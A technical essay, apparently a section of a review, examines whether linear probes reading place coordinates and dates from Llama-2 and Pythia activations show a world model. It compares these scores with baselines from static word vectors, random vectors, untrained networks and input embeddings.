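In the much larger set of places from the 2023 study, words associated with eastern places include British spellings, and words associated with western places include the names of American universities. These words have little to do with longitude itself, but Britain, India and Australia all lie east of the United States, so a vector that reflects which kind of English people use to write about a place also separates east from west. A probe can use this separation to help predict longitude, even if the vectors contain nothing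 like a grid of coordinates.

Barenholtz also tested how much the probe depends on particular kinds of words, such as country names. He took the GloVe vectors of 68 country names, found up to 20 directions that account for most of their variation, removed those directions from every place's vector and fitted a new probe. In the first version, with 100 cities, the R² for latitude fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it far less, and he concluded that country names were the main carrier of the signal.

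The latest version repeats this on 33,500 places from the 2023 data. Removing the country-name directions now lowers the R² for latitude by only 0.095, from 0.47. Removing the directions of matched random words lowers it by 0.032, so the effect of country names is still about three times that of the control. For longitude, the drop is 0.091 for country names and 0.055 for random words. Removing region or climate words lowers the R² for latitude slightly more than removing random words does, but removing compass, economic or cultural terms does not.

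The number of cities and the control both changed between the versions, and both changes probably matter. With about 80 training cities and 300 dimensions, a probe has little chance of fitting substitutes for its best directions once they are removed, and an R² computed on about 20 test cities can change a lot. Twenty random directions out of 300 hold about 7% of the variance on average, while the country-name directions hold 17% of the variance of the place vectors, so part of the original contrast came from removing more of the vector. The new control is stricter because it uses directions from real words of similar frequency.

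The small sample probably also explains why the probe in the first version failed badly on population and GDP per capita, with negative R² values. Barenholtz took this failure as evidence that probes pick up only what shapes the use of words. But Gupta and colleagues predicted countries' GDP per capita almost as well as their location, and Liétard and colleagues got an error reduction of 0.628 for city populations from Word2Vec with a linear probe. Word vectors therefore seem to contain more of this information than a probe could detect with only 100 cities.

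None of this harms the main argument, which needs only the probe scores and not a list of responsible words. The smaller drop actually fits the theory of Karkada and colleagues better than the original did, because they expect position to be spread over the associations of a very large part of the vocabulary. It does undermine the simple story in which a handful of country names do most of the work. (Removing the directions of country names is also not the same as removing the information about which country a place is in, which other words can carry.)

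### Whether the source matters

Even if everything a language model encodes about where places are came from co-occurrence, that wouldn't obviously make it less of a representation of the world. People write about Memphis and Nashville together because the two cities are close. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, position is a hidden variable that shapes the co-occurrence counts, and learning compact vectors from those counts recovers it. On this account, a rudimentary version of what Gurnee and Tegmark call a world model emerges from the correlations they contrast it with.

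People also learn most of what they know about the positions of distant cities from maps and reading, and we don't usually discount their knowledge for that reason. Gatti et al. argue that a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory. Even Barenholtz, in the first version of his paper, wrote that the co-occurrence patterns of language contain a "compressed relational map" of geography, climate and history.

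A predictor can recover calling codes from word vectors, but it would be strange to say that the vectors represent calling codes. They contain information about regions, which the predictor converts into codes using examples from its training. A latitude probe could likewise convert information about climate, language and colonial history into degrees. To count as a map in a stronger sense, the representation would have to support things that people do with maps, such as working out the distance between two places that no text mentions together. This test of use is close to what Davis asked for, and a language model could pass or fail it wherever its information came from.

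People who think language models contain a map can therefore respond in two ways. They can accept that word vectors also contain a coarse map, in which case a high R² is evidence of a map but doesn't distinguish a language model from a table of word counts. Or they can argue that a map requires more than coordinates a probe can read, in which case the probe scores aren't enough to show that either language models or word vectors contain one.

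## Untrained networks, random features and bag-of-tokens predictors

A probe can beat guessing even when words are represented by random numbers instead of vectors learned from text. As long as the representation distinguishes one word from another, the probe can learn from its training names which words are common in which region.

### How random vectors can predict latitude

Suppose we give every token t a vector rₜ of d random numbers and never change it. We then represent a name of m tokens by the average of its tokens' vectors:

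x = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

A linear probe with weights w and constant b predicts

ŷ = b + w·x = b + (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m, where cₜ = w·rₜ

The number cₜ depends only on the token, so the probe gives a token such as "Dallas" the same contribution, in degrees north or south, whatever tokens surround it. The prediction for a name is the average of its tokens' contributions plus a constant. The probe is therefore a bag-of-tokens predictor, and the order of the tokens does not affect its prediction.

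With random vectors as long as Llama-2-7B's activations, the probe has only 4,096 weights for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it can't set each token's contribution separately. The restriction is limited because only the tokens that occur in the names matter. Two random vectors of this length are also almost at right angles, with a cosine typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the probe can raise one token's contribution with little effect on any other, although the small effects add up over thousands of tokens. If the vectors had at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in use, the probe could match any regression on token counts.

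A ridge probe's prediction for a new name depends on how similar the name's vector is to the vectors of the training names. With random vectors, two names are similar roughly to the extent that they share tokens. A name that shares tokens with many training names gets a prediction close to theirs, while one that shares none gets a prediction close to the overall mean. Only the first kind of name raises R² above 0.

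The same algebra applies to trained vectors, so a linear probe on their average also gives each token a fixed contribution. Training the vectors matters for tokens that are rare or missing in the names used to train the probe. A random vector for "Nebraska" is no closer to the one for "Iowa" than to the one for "Ghana", so a probe trained without Nebraska will give it an arbitrary contribution. Trained vectors for neighbouring states are alike, so the probe will give them similar contributions.

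### Iowa's Dallas County

Names like "Iowa's Dallas County" make up about a quarter of the world places. To see how much they can give away, imagine a dataset with equal numbers of counties from Iowa and Texas, all named in this way. Say that each name has four tokens: the state, "'s", the county's own name and "County". Iowa's counties lie around 42° north and those of Texas around 31°, and we can suppose that within each state they scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of one degree. (Texas is really more spread out, which would lower the score below somewhat.)

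The tokens "'s" and "County" occur in every name, so they can't distinguish the counties. The probe does well if it sets the constant to 36.5, the contribution of "Iowa" to 22, that of "Texas" to −22 and that of every other token to 0. For the held-out Dallas County, Iowa, it predicts 36.5 + 22/4 = 42, and the true latitude is 41.7. The total variance of the latitudes is 5.5² + 1² = 31.25, and the probe leaves only 1 of that unexplained, so its R² is 1 − 1/31.25 = 0.97 even though it predicts the same latitude for every county in Iowa.

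Adding some landmarks from the city of Dallas to the training names gives "Dallas" a negative contribution. If that contribution is −8, the prediction for the county in Iowa moves two degrees south. A language model can use "Iowa's" to work out that this is a different Dallas, but a bag-of-tokens predictor can't, so names like this are useful for studying how a model uses context.

Gurnee and Tegmark's word order hides the state from the probe at layer 0, where the last token is "County", but in an untrained network it hides the state only at that layer. With the usual small initial weights, the attention scores are all close to zero, so each token attends about equally to itself and to everything before it. The last position then receives roughly an average of the whole name, passed through a random matrix, on top of its own vector. A probe on this activation is close to the predictor above,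 with some extra weight on the last token. R² should therefore rise after layer 0 even without training, but averaging gives no reason to expect it to keep rising through half of the network, as it does in the trained models.

Gurnee and Tegmark kept works by the same creator together when they split the data, but they describe no such precaution for places in the same state. They do warn that the many British railway stations could introduce unwanted correlations that affect the probes. The derivation explains how this could happen, since "station" would get a contribution that points towards Britain.

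The other datasets contain similar clues. The United States dataset includes zip codes, whose first digit runs from 0 in New England to 9 on the Pacific coast. Llama-2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a token count would record the digits but not their order. A predictor that reads the characters in order could learn the whole pattern from the labels. Among the historical figures, the "of" in "Blanche of Castile" suggests the Middle Ages. The headlines probably reveal the most. One of Gurnee and Tegmark's examples is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", and a regression on word counts would soon learn that headlines with "Socially Distanced" date from 2020.

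### Untrained networks on grammatical tasks

Most of the published evidence on untrained networks concerns grammar. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to label each word of a sentence from the activations of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state along. One task was to name the part of speech. The other was CCG supertagging, which assigns a more detailed category that specifies how the word combines with its neighbours. These are the accuracies in percent when they trained the classifiers on all the available data:

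| What the classifier receives | Part of speech | CCG category |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the word's most frequent label | 89.9 | 71.6 |
| Random word vectors (layer 0) | 90.2 | 71.6 |
| Untrained LSTM, layer 1 | 93.7 | 85.4 |
| Untrained LSTM, layer 2 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Trained language model, layer 2 | 96.4 | 92.5 |

Random word vectors do almost exactly as well as looking up the most frequent label for each word, as we'd expect if each word makes a fixed contribution. The trained model's word vectors also score 90.2 and 71.6, so with this much labelled data it seems to be enough to know which word it is. Adding a single untrained layer raises the CCG score by nearly 14 points, because the layer mixes the neighbouring words into the state at each position and the classifier learns from the labels what those neighbours imply. Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to identify the neighbouring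 words and confirmed that they can be recovered. The lower untrained layers contained relatively more information about close neighbours, and the upper ones about distant neighbours.

On CCG, the trained model scores 20.9 points higher than the lookup, and an untrained layer achieves 13.8 points of that gain, about two thirds. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the lookup would attribute all 20.9 points to training.

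*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) made a similar but much larger comparison, with 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task was to identify a grammatical feature of one word in a sentence, such as its case, gender, number or tense. Probes on the trained multilingual BERT averaged 90.4% accuracy across the tasks. The average fell to 73.5% when the layers were random but the input embeddings were still the trained ones, and to 67.0% when everything was random. Always guessing the most frequent label got 41.0%. The corresponding probe accuracies for XLM-RoBERTa were 91.8%, 74.7% and 70.1%.

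Acs and colleagues then masked some of the words around the target, or shuffled the sentence. This changed the accuracy on the untrained models by less than one percentage point. They inferred that the probes on these models depend mostly on which words are present and hardly at all on their order. They therefore decided not to use random models as baselines, since picking up word identity is quite different from picking up grammar. Their main baseline was a small network that reads the sentence character by character and learns only from the 2,000 training sentences of each task. It beat the trained models on 8 of the 247 tasks, and never by much.

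For coordinates, this is a reason to use the random baseline. The worry about "Iowa" is that a probe could get the location from word identity alone, and an untrained network measures how well a probe can do that. But Acs and colleagues are right that equal scores can have different sources. If an untrained Llama scored 0.4 on the world places, it would not follow that 0.4 of the trained model's 0.88 came from shared tokens, because the trained model might locate those same places by recalling facts about them.

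A baseline's accuracy also depends on its size. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela compared averages of pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors with random projections of the same vectors to 4,096 dimensions. The projections raised accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8%, although only the classifier was trained. They recommend comparing an encoder with a random one of the same size, which for Llama-2-7B means 4,096-dimensional random vectors. Of the two trained sentence encoders they tested, InferSent averaged 1.7 points above the best random encoder over ten tasks, and SkipThought averaged 0.4 points below it.

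The random encoders did poorly where word order matters. The random combinations scored 49.8% at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, which is no better than chance, while SkipThought scored 69.4%. But the random combinations did better at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, scoring 97.1% to SkipThought's 79.9%. A trained encoder can evidently lose information about the exact words, so an untrained network can outperform it on a task that depends only on word identity.

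### Random labels instead of random weights

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks also measure what a probe can do without help from the representation's learned structure, but they replace the labels rather than the representation. Each word gets a random label from the real task's label set and keeps it wherever it occurs, so the probe can only memorize. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

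Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, used the same control for parts of speech. They tested BERT and ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. With a nonlinear probe on ELMo's layer 0, accuracy was 0.92 for the real labels and 0.95 for the arbitrary ones, so the 0.92 is weak evidence that the layer encodes grammar. On the top layer, accuracy was 0.93 for the real labels and 0.82 for the arbitrary ones. Following Hewitt and Liang, they attribute the difference to the lower layer preserving word identity better. A linear probe did worse on the control for layer 0 but still reached about 0.75, which shows that linear probes can memorize too.

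A control task tests the trained representation on labels that no longer match the world, while an untrained network keeps the true labels and removes what the model learned. The difference is important for place names because shuffling coordinates among whole names reduces every predictor's score to about 0, including that of a bag-of-tokens predictor. A probe can therefore pass the control task even if much of its score on the true coordinates comes from shared tokens.

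A closer counterpart to Hewitt and Liang's method would assign random coordinates to each token and label every name with the average of its tokens' coordinates. Held-out names would then be predictable, but only from their tokens. If a probe on a middle layer of Llama-2 predicted these invented coordinates poorly and the real ones well, shared tokens could not be the main explanation for its success on the real ones. This test would not require retraining the model.

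Even when two representations end up with the same accuracy, one may make the probe's job much easier. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed to measure this by description length. Imagine sending a list of labels to somebody who already has the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels in full, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then serve to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total number of bits is

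L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block's correct labels. If the probe learns quickly, it becomes confident early and the total is small. If it has to memorize one word after another, the total is large even when the final accuracy is good. Hernandez and Andreas report that in Voita and Titov's experiments, parts of speech and grammatical dependencies took fewer bits than the control labels did.

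The paper's results on an untrained BERT suggest why it is useful to count the dimensions a probe needs. The untrained model's accuracies were considerably lower than the trained model's, though the gap was smaller for parts of speech. Even there, the probe needed 14 dimensions of layer 1 to come within 0.05 of its best accuracy, compared with 5 in the trained BERT.

A simple way to apply the same idea to latitude and longitude would be to plot R² against the number of training names. A bag-of-tokens predictor needs training names that contain "Iowa" before it can place Iowa, and likewise for "Ohio", so its score should climb slowly. A representation with a single direction for latitude should score well after a few hundred names. This comparison would be more informative than the final R², because with 39,585 names even a slow learner is trained on most of the common tokens.

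### A taxi and a planet

Two studies from 2026 report R² for coordinates in an untrained network, with opposite results. Both examine transformers that Vafa and colleagues had set up to test whether next-step prediction produces a world model, and these transformers are not language models.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, study a model trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. The model receives a token for the origin, one for the destination and a list of turns, such as north or southwest, and predicts the next turn. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the model's activations from the points where rides passed through it and subtracted the overall mean, which gave a vector of 1,600 numbers. They fitted a ridge probe for latitude and longitude to 80% of these vectors and tested it on the rest. R² was 0.988 for both coordinates with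 the trained model, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude with the same architecture and random weights.

Since these are scores on held-out intersections, overfitting can't account for them. The way Beckmann and colleagues made the vectors probably can, though this is an inference and not something they tested. Every ride's input contains its destination, and in the training data a ride typically starts only nine moves away from it. A random network mixes the destination's random vector into the activations of the whole ride. Averaging over all the rides through an intersection v then gives something like

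vector for v ≈ Σ (share of the rides through v that go to d) × r_d

with the sum running over all destinations d. There is a similar term for the origins. Two intersections a block apart lie on the way to many of the same destinations, so their averages are similar, and the similarity fades with distance. This is the same kind of table that Karkada and colleagues analysed for word vectors, with rides in place of texts. The network contributes only random numbers. The counting happens in the averaging, and it is enough to get about half of the variance.

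If this is right, shuffling the origins and destinations among the rides before computing the averages would reduce the random score to nearly 0. It also means that an "untrained" baseline can contain information from the data, because an average over thousands of rides is already a statistical summary of them.

Beckmann and colleagues also report a control with shuffled labels, in which a probe identified the correct intersection 0.03% of the time, close to chance among 4,516 intersections. A probe can therefore fail almost completely with shuffled labels even when a probe on the untrained version of the same model recovers half of the map. Their evidence also includes an intervention in 200 test scenes, where they subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for an intersection next to the goal. The model then chose the turn that would be correct from the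 new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines a transformer trained on the positions of planets around a star. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token with its own vector of 768 numbers. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in these vectors that matches the bins' true positions. They report an R² of about 0 before training and about 0.86 afterwards for both axes.

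Nothing could leak here, because each item is a single token that no other item contains. What the probe learns about bin 3,000 doesn't help it predict bin 3,001, even though the two are neighbours in space. Liu and colleagues also didn't average over orbits, because they probed the token vectors themselves and not the activations from processing a sequence. The Manhattan vectors differ in both respects. If Liu and colleagues had averaged an untrained network's activations over every orbit that passes through a bin, they might well have found a score above 0 too.

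Their figure of 0 is only approximate. They describe no held-out bins, and when least squares fits 768 random inputs to 7,000 points, it accounts for about 768/7,000, or 11%, of the variance among those points by chance. As they note, if the vectors had more dimensions than there are tokens, even random ones could be fitted perfectly. The chance part disappears on new bins. Correcting the trained score for it would lower that score by only a few hundredths.

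The trained score of 0.86 is about as high as Llama-2-7B's score on the world places. But when Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using positions decoded from the trained model's vectors, the points formed four fuzzy clusters, one for each quadrant. The probe had recovered roughly where things were but lost the fine structure within each quadrant.

Place names fall between these two cases. Unlike the bins, they share tokens, but each name goes through the model only once, so there is no averaging over contexts as in Manhattan. Neither 0.5 nor 0 is a good guess for an untrained Llama's score on them.

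### No figure for Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark tested neither an untrained network nor a token count. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used a small Pythia model for its randomization test, so the result doesn't show how much of Llama-2-7B's score depends on training. That amount has not been measured, and this part of the case against the maps rests on a derivation and on evidence from other tasks.

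These baselines would be easy to run because the names, coordinates and code are public. A ridge regression on token counts, with the original split, would show how well shared tokens alone predict the coordinates. A small character-level network like the one Acs and colleagues used could also use spelling and order, including patterns such as "-shire" or the first digit of a zip code. The last comparison would require running the names through a Llama-2-7B with random weights and probing the last token as before. It would also help to score names that begin with a state or province separately, because their tokens reveal the most about location.

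If a token count scored 0.1 on the world places, we could mostly dismiss this explanation. A score of 0.5 would make it misleading to cite 0.88 without qualification, but it would also weaken the argument from word associations. Static word vectors do not score much higher than 0.5 on these places, and a probe can use them to recognize "Iowa" just as it can use random vectors. Some of their score may therefore come from the training labels rather than from geography the vectors learned from text.

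The word vectors can't be working only as labels that identify each word, since they also did well in the studies of cities, whose names have few words in common. To find out how much of their performance on the 2023 data comes from labeling, one would have to replace each word's vector with 300 random numbers and fit the probe again.

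## The model's own input embeddings

A probe on the model's input embeddings (layer 0) tests what training stored in the vectors for single tokens, before attention combines them. A baseline with random token vectors can't test this, because those vectors let a probe recognize a word but contain nothing the model learned about it.

The input embeddings are the fairest baseline in training text and vector size, because they come from the same text as the later layers and have the same number of dimensions. If a probe does better on a later layer, the difference can't be due to the amount of text or the number of probe inputs.

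### One token or all of them

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Caspian Sea" into "Cas", "pian" and "Sea". Three tokens is the median length under Pythia's tokenizer. At the last position, layer 0 contains only the vector for "Sea", so the probe must make the same prediction for the Caspian Sea, the North Sea and the Coral Sea. It can't do much better than predicting the average position of the seas in its training set.

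The average of the three vectors

x = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) / 3

contains something from every token. But "Cas" could also begin Casablanca or Castile, so its vector mixes the associations of many words, and "pian" means very little by itself. Nothing in the average says that these two fragments, in this order, name a body of water between Europe and Asia. In a later layer, the activation at "Sea" can draw on all three tokens and on whatever the model learned about the Caspian Sea as a whole.

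Barenholtz fitted the same ridge probe to the last token's embedding, to the average and to a later layer. He scored them on the same 6,690 held-out places and 7,316 held-out historical figures:

| Model | What the probe receives | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Year of death R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Last token's embedding | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Average of the name's embeddings | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
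| Llama-2-7B | Selected later layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Last token's embedding | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Average of the name's embeddings | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Selected later layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

He selected the later layer using validation names taken from the training set, so the choice doesn't inflate the test scores. It was layer 24 of 32 in every case except Pythia's year of death, where it was layer 28.

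The final token alone accounts for about half (0.49) of the variance in coordinates. Endings such as "-shire" and "-abad" are regional, as are many last words of place names. But without a score for random vectors, we don't know how much of the 0.49 comes from the embeddings and how much from the training labels.

The last token's embedding is less useful for predicting when somebody died. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in a name helps a lot, perhaps because first names and titles go in and out of use. For places, averaging adds only 0.02 to 0.04.

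### What the rise across the layers shows

The input embeddings score well below the later layers. Barenholtz argues that averaging the tokens' embeddings does not close the gap, so most of the rise in score must come from processing in context.

This is convincing for places. Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude rises by 0.39 from the last token to the later layer, and averaging accounts for only 0.04 of that. For the other place scores, averaging accounts for between 8% and 14% of the rise. For year of death, however, it accounts for 0.21 of 0.47 in Llama-2-7B and 0.18 of 0.36 in Pythia-2.8B. Access to the rest of the name therefore accounts for about as much of the rise in year-of-death scores as everything else the layers do, so "most" is an overstatement.

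The two models also have almost identical averages, but Llama-2-7B's later layer is 0.12 ahead on latitude, 0.09 on longitude and 0.08 on year of death. If larger models scored higher only because they had better input embeddings, the argument from model size would fail. In this pair the difference arises almost entirely after layer 0. (The models differ in training text as well as size, so this doesn't show which of the two is responsible.)

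Barenholtz gave the models each name by itself, with no surrounding sentence to hint at the location. A token's context in these experiments is therefore only the other tokens in the name, plus a marker at the start for Llama-2.

It's also worth being careful about what the layers can add. The input embeddings of a name, taken in order, already identify the name completely, and the later activations are computed from them. Someone with a good enough lookup table could therefore get the coordinates from layer 0. The layers use what the model's weights learned in training to turn the name into a form from which a linear probe can read a location. At least three kinds of processing could do this:

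- The model may recognize the entity and recall facts about it, such as its country.
- It may use one token to settle the meaning of another, as when "Iowa's" rules out the Dallas in Texas.
- It may compute something like a position on a map.

All three would raise R² above the average of the embeddings, and a model could well do all of them for the same name.

The lower scores for names in capitals are some evidence that reassembling the name matters. Gurnee and Tegmark think capitals likely interfere with "detokenizing", the step in which a model reassembles words from their fragments. This fits recall, which needs a recognized entity, but a model would also have to reassemble the name before locating the place on a map.

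Another of their results shows why the last token's embedding is a poor starting point for measuring the rise. Their scores for headlines improved notably when they added a period to each headline and probed the period instead of the last word. At layer 0 the period has the same vector after every headline, so a probe there can't do better than guessing the mean. Moving the probe to the period would lower the layer-0 score to about 0 and make the rise look larger, even though the headline's words are just as informative as before. A baseline that averages the embeddings of the headline's own tokens wouldn't change.

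Single-token names would help to isolate recall, because they have no fragments to assemble and no neighbouring tokens to settle their meaning. They make up about 3% of the names under Pythia's tokenizer, and for them the last token and the average are the same vector. If R² still rose steeply between layer 0 and layer 24, the layers would have to be retrieving or computing the location from that single token. Barenholtz doesn't report a separate score for these names. The group would be small and probably rather famous, and a rise wouldn't show whether the model retrieved a country or a position.

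### A better stand-in for the whole name

Averaging token embeddings is a weak way to represent a name because it discards the order of the tokens, keeps each token's contribution the same whatever the other tokens are, and gives "of" as much weight as "Castile". A better way of combining the same vectors could close some of the 0.35 gap on latitude between the average and Llama-2-7B's later layer.

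Work on grammar offers two ways to do this. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, compared several language models with their own layer-0 vectors on eight kinds of labelling task. Their probe learned how much weight to give each token in a phrase. In simplified form, it replaced the plain average with

x = Σ αₜeₜ, where αₜ = exp(u·eₜ) / Σₛ exp(u·eₛ)

and learned u from the labels. With place names, such a probe could learn to give "Iowa" a large weight and "County" almost none. The task closest to the present one was to say whether a name refers to a person, a place, an organization or something else. The input embeddings of BERT-large scored 91.8 on it, and the full model scored 96.5. (These are F1 scores, which count both wrong and missed labels, out of 100.) Fixed token vectors can evidently go a long way towards identifying the type of thing a name refers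 to, though type is much easier than location.

Tenney and colleagues also let the probe combine each vector with its neighbours through a small convolutional layer, which detects patterns in a short window of tokens. Including one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap between ELMo's layer 0 and the full model, averaged over the tasks, and including two closed 79%. A window of that size would cover a typical place name.

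I would not expect a convolutional probe to close as much of the gap for coordinates as for grammar. Grammatical patterns recur often, so a probe can learn them from labelled examples. "Cas" followed by "pian" may occur in only a few of the roughly 30,000 training names, and nothing about those two vectors indicates where the Caspian is. The probe could still learn "New" followed by "York", and many regional endings that the tokenizer splits. If it still fell far short of 0.88, that would be better evidence than the plain average provides that the later layers use knowledge about particular places.

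The comparison also depends on scoring the two representations separately. A later layer may lose some details of the wording while it gains other information, and its separate score only shows the net result. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure instead what a layer adds when the probe keeps the baseline. As *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains, this takes one probe on the baseline B and another on B joined to the layer's activation A:

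added information = U(Y | B) − U(Y | B, A)

U is the uncertainty about the target Y that remains after the probe makes its prediction. Hewitt and colleagues found usable information about parts of speech and similar properties in deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

We can estimate how much this could matter for latitude by using R² in place of uncertainty. A probe on both Llama-2-7B's later layer and the average embedding should score at least about 0.88, and it can't score above 1, so the layer adds about 0.35 to 0.47 to the average embedding's 0.53. Subtracting the separate scores gives 0.35, the bottom of that range, so if anything this comparison understates what the layers contribute.

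### Trained embeddings under random layers

Tenney and colleagues used a further baseline that kept ELMo's trained embeddings but replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random orthonormal matrices, which mix the numbers in a vector without changing its length. This baseline did significantly better than the embeddings alone, but the trained weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement.

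Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated this test and also measured description length, which is smaller when the probe learns quickly. These are their results for the first layer above the embeddings, as accuracy in percent, with thousands of bits in brackets:

| Task | Embeddings alone | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
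| Type of phrase | 75.9 (1,149) | 77.6 (1,081) | 86.4 (570) |
| Grammatical dependency | 80.9 (175) | 90.3 (106) | 94.0 (74) |
| Type of named entity | 92.3 (40) | 93.5 (35) | 95.0 (27) |
| Relation between two things | 55.8 (15.9) | 69.1 (11.8) | 75.2 (8.8) |

The trained layer matters much more for some tasks than for others. Random mixing accounts for only 1.7 of the 10.5 points gained on types of phrase, but 9.4 of the 13.1 gained on dependencies. Voita and Titov write that the gain from context is at least twice as large in the trained model, which is about right for their compression ratios. Measured in bits saved, however, the random layer provides more than two thirds of the gain on dependencies.

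They also found that the second random layer had practically the same description length as the first. This supports the expectation that an untrained network would gain most of what it can from mixing tokens in its early layers, and that a steady rise through half of Llama-2's layers requires training. But ELMo has only two such layers, so it is weak evidence about a network with 32.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did roughly the reverse and randomized the embeddings. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, starting from either GloVe or random word vectors, and then probed the sentence vectors for grammatical properties. In the simplest network, which adds up the word vectors, a probe for tense reached 83.7% with GloVe and 60.1% with random vectors, where guessing gives 50%. In a network that reads the words in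 order and averages its states, the probe reached 82.5% and 61.4%. Most of the information about tense came with the word vectors, but a researcher who saw only the 82.5% might conclude that the network had learned it.

Ravichander and colleagues also made sure that no word revealing the answer appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't memorize those words. The equivalent for places would be to hold out every name that contains "Nebraska" and test whether a probe on the average embedding still places those names near Iowa. A random vector for "Nebraska" would not help the probe on those names, so success would have to come from information in the trained embedding.

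Comparing the full model with both random and trained token vectors would be just as useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this for RoBERTa's grammatical knowledge in *Probing Across Time*, using random vectors and GloVe vectors as separate baselines under the same kind of linear classifier. For Llama-2-7B, one could probe the last token in a fully random network, again after restoring the trained embeddings, and again after restoring the trained layers. The first increase in R² would show what training stored in the token embeddings. The second would show what the trained layers contribute beyond a random mixture of those embeddings, which is a harder test than beating their average.

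## Static word vectors and static entity vectors on the same names

Static word vectors contain nothing from the language model under test, so their scores are the most direct test of the argument from word associations. Barenholtz has measured these scores twice. They seemed to come close to Llama-2-7B's in the March 2026 version of his paper, but they fall well short in the revised version of October 2026.

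### The first measurement, on 100 cities

In March, Barenholtz fitted ridge probes to the GloVe and Word2Vec vectors of 100 cities and 194 historical figures. R² ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the cities' coordinates, although his abstract gives the lower end as 0.71, and was about 0.5 for the figures' birth years. Llama-2-7B's published score on world places is 0.88, so a reader could easily conclude that the language model added almost nothing. *New Paper*, an announcement from Barenholtz's MPCR Lab, made the result sound even stronger by giving 0.71 to 0.87 as the range for city coordinates and birth years together.

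A hundred cities are too few to support this. For n held-out items, the standard error of R² is very roughly

SE ≈ 2 √R² (1 − R²) / √n

With 20 test cities and an R² of 0.71, the standard error is 0.11, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Even if all 100 cities take a turn in the test set, the standard error is still 0.05. The 80 training cities are also too few to determine 300 weights. When Karkada and colleagues decoded years from word vectors trained on Wikipedia, the error on held-out years peaked when the probe had as many inputs as training years. The penalty in ridge regression reduces this effect, but the score then depends a good deal on the strength of the penalty.

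The choice of cities probably matters even more. Barenholtz selected names that were in the word vectors' vocabulary, and he warned that this might favour easier cases. The 39,585 places used for the 0.88 result include railway stations, lakes and counties, many of them with names made of several common words. Word2Vec had also done fairly well on cities in the 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, where its score corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.75, in the middle of the March range. The March scores may therefore be about right for large cities but a poor guide to how word vectors would do on the places that Llama-2 had to locate. For people, Barenholtz predicted years of birth, while Gurnee and Tegmark predicted years of death.

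### The released places and figures

In the October version, Barenholtz replaces the small sets of cities, including one of 272 from an earlier version, with the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released. He keeps their split between training and test names, represents each name by the plain average of its words' 300-dimensional vectors, and fits the same kind of ridge probe.

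He does this with three sets of vectors. GloVe learned from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire, Word2Vec from about 100 billion tokens of Google News, and fastText from Wikipedia and news. These are their scores on roughly 7,000 test names per dataset, with the published scores for Llama-2-7B:

| Representation | Places covered | Figures covered | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Average of the two | Year of death R² |
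|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 85% | 98% | 0.469 | 0.526 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Word2Vec | 88% | 97% | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.421 |
| fastText | 92% | 98% | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.590 | 0.574 |
| Llama-2-7B | all | all | – | – | 0.881 | 0.785 |

The best word vectors account for 59% of the variance in places' coordinates and 57% of the variance in figures' year of death, so they recover much of what the language model does. But the language model accounts for 29 percentage points more of the variance for places and 21 points more for figures.

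These gaps are far too large to be chance. With 6,690 test places, the formula above gives a 95% interval of about ±0.02 around GloVe's latitude score and less than ±0.01 around Llama-2-7B's. These intervals are too narrow because the formula treats every place as independent, and hundreds of them are British railway stations. Resampling whole countries would widen the intervals, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 0.29.

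Barenholtz also divided the names that GloVe covers into five random parts and tested probes on each part in turn. GloVe's median errors were 12 degrees of latitude and 34 degrees of longitude, the latter a little less than the difference in longitude between London and Moscow. Llama-2-7B's were 3 and 8 degrees. The language model's advantage was much smaller for year of death, where the median error was 174 years for GloVe and 101 years for Llama-2-7B.

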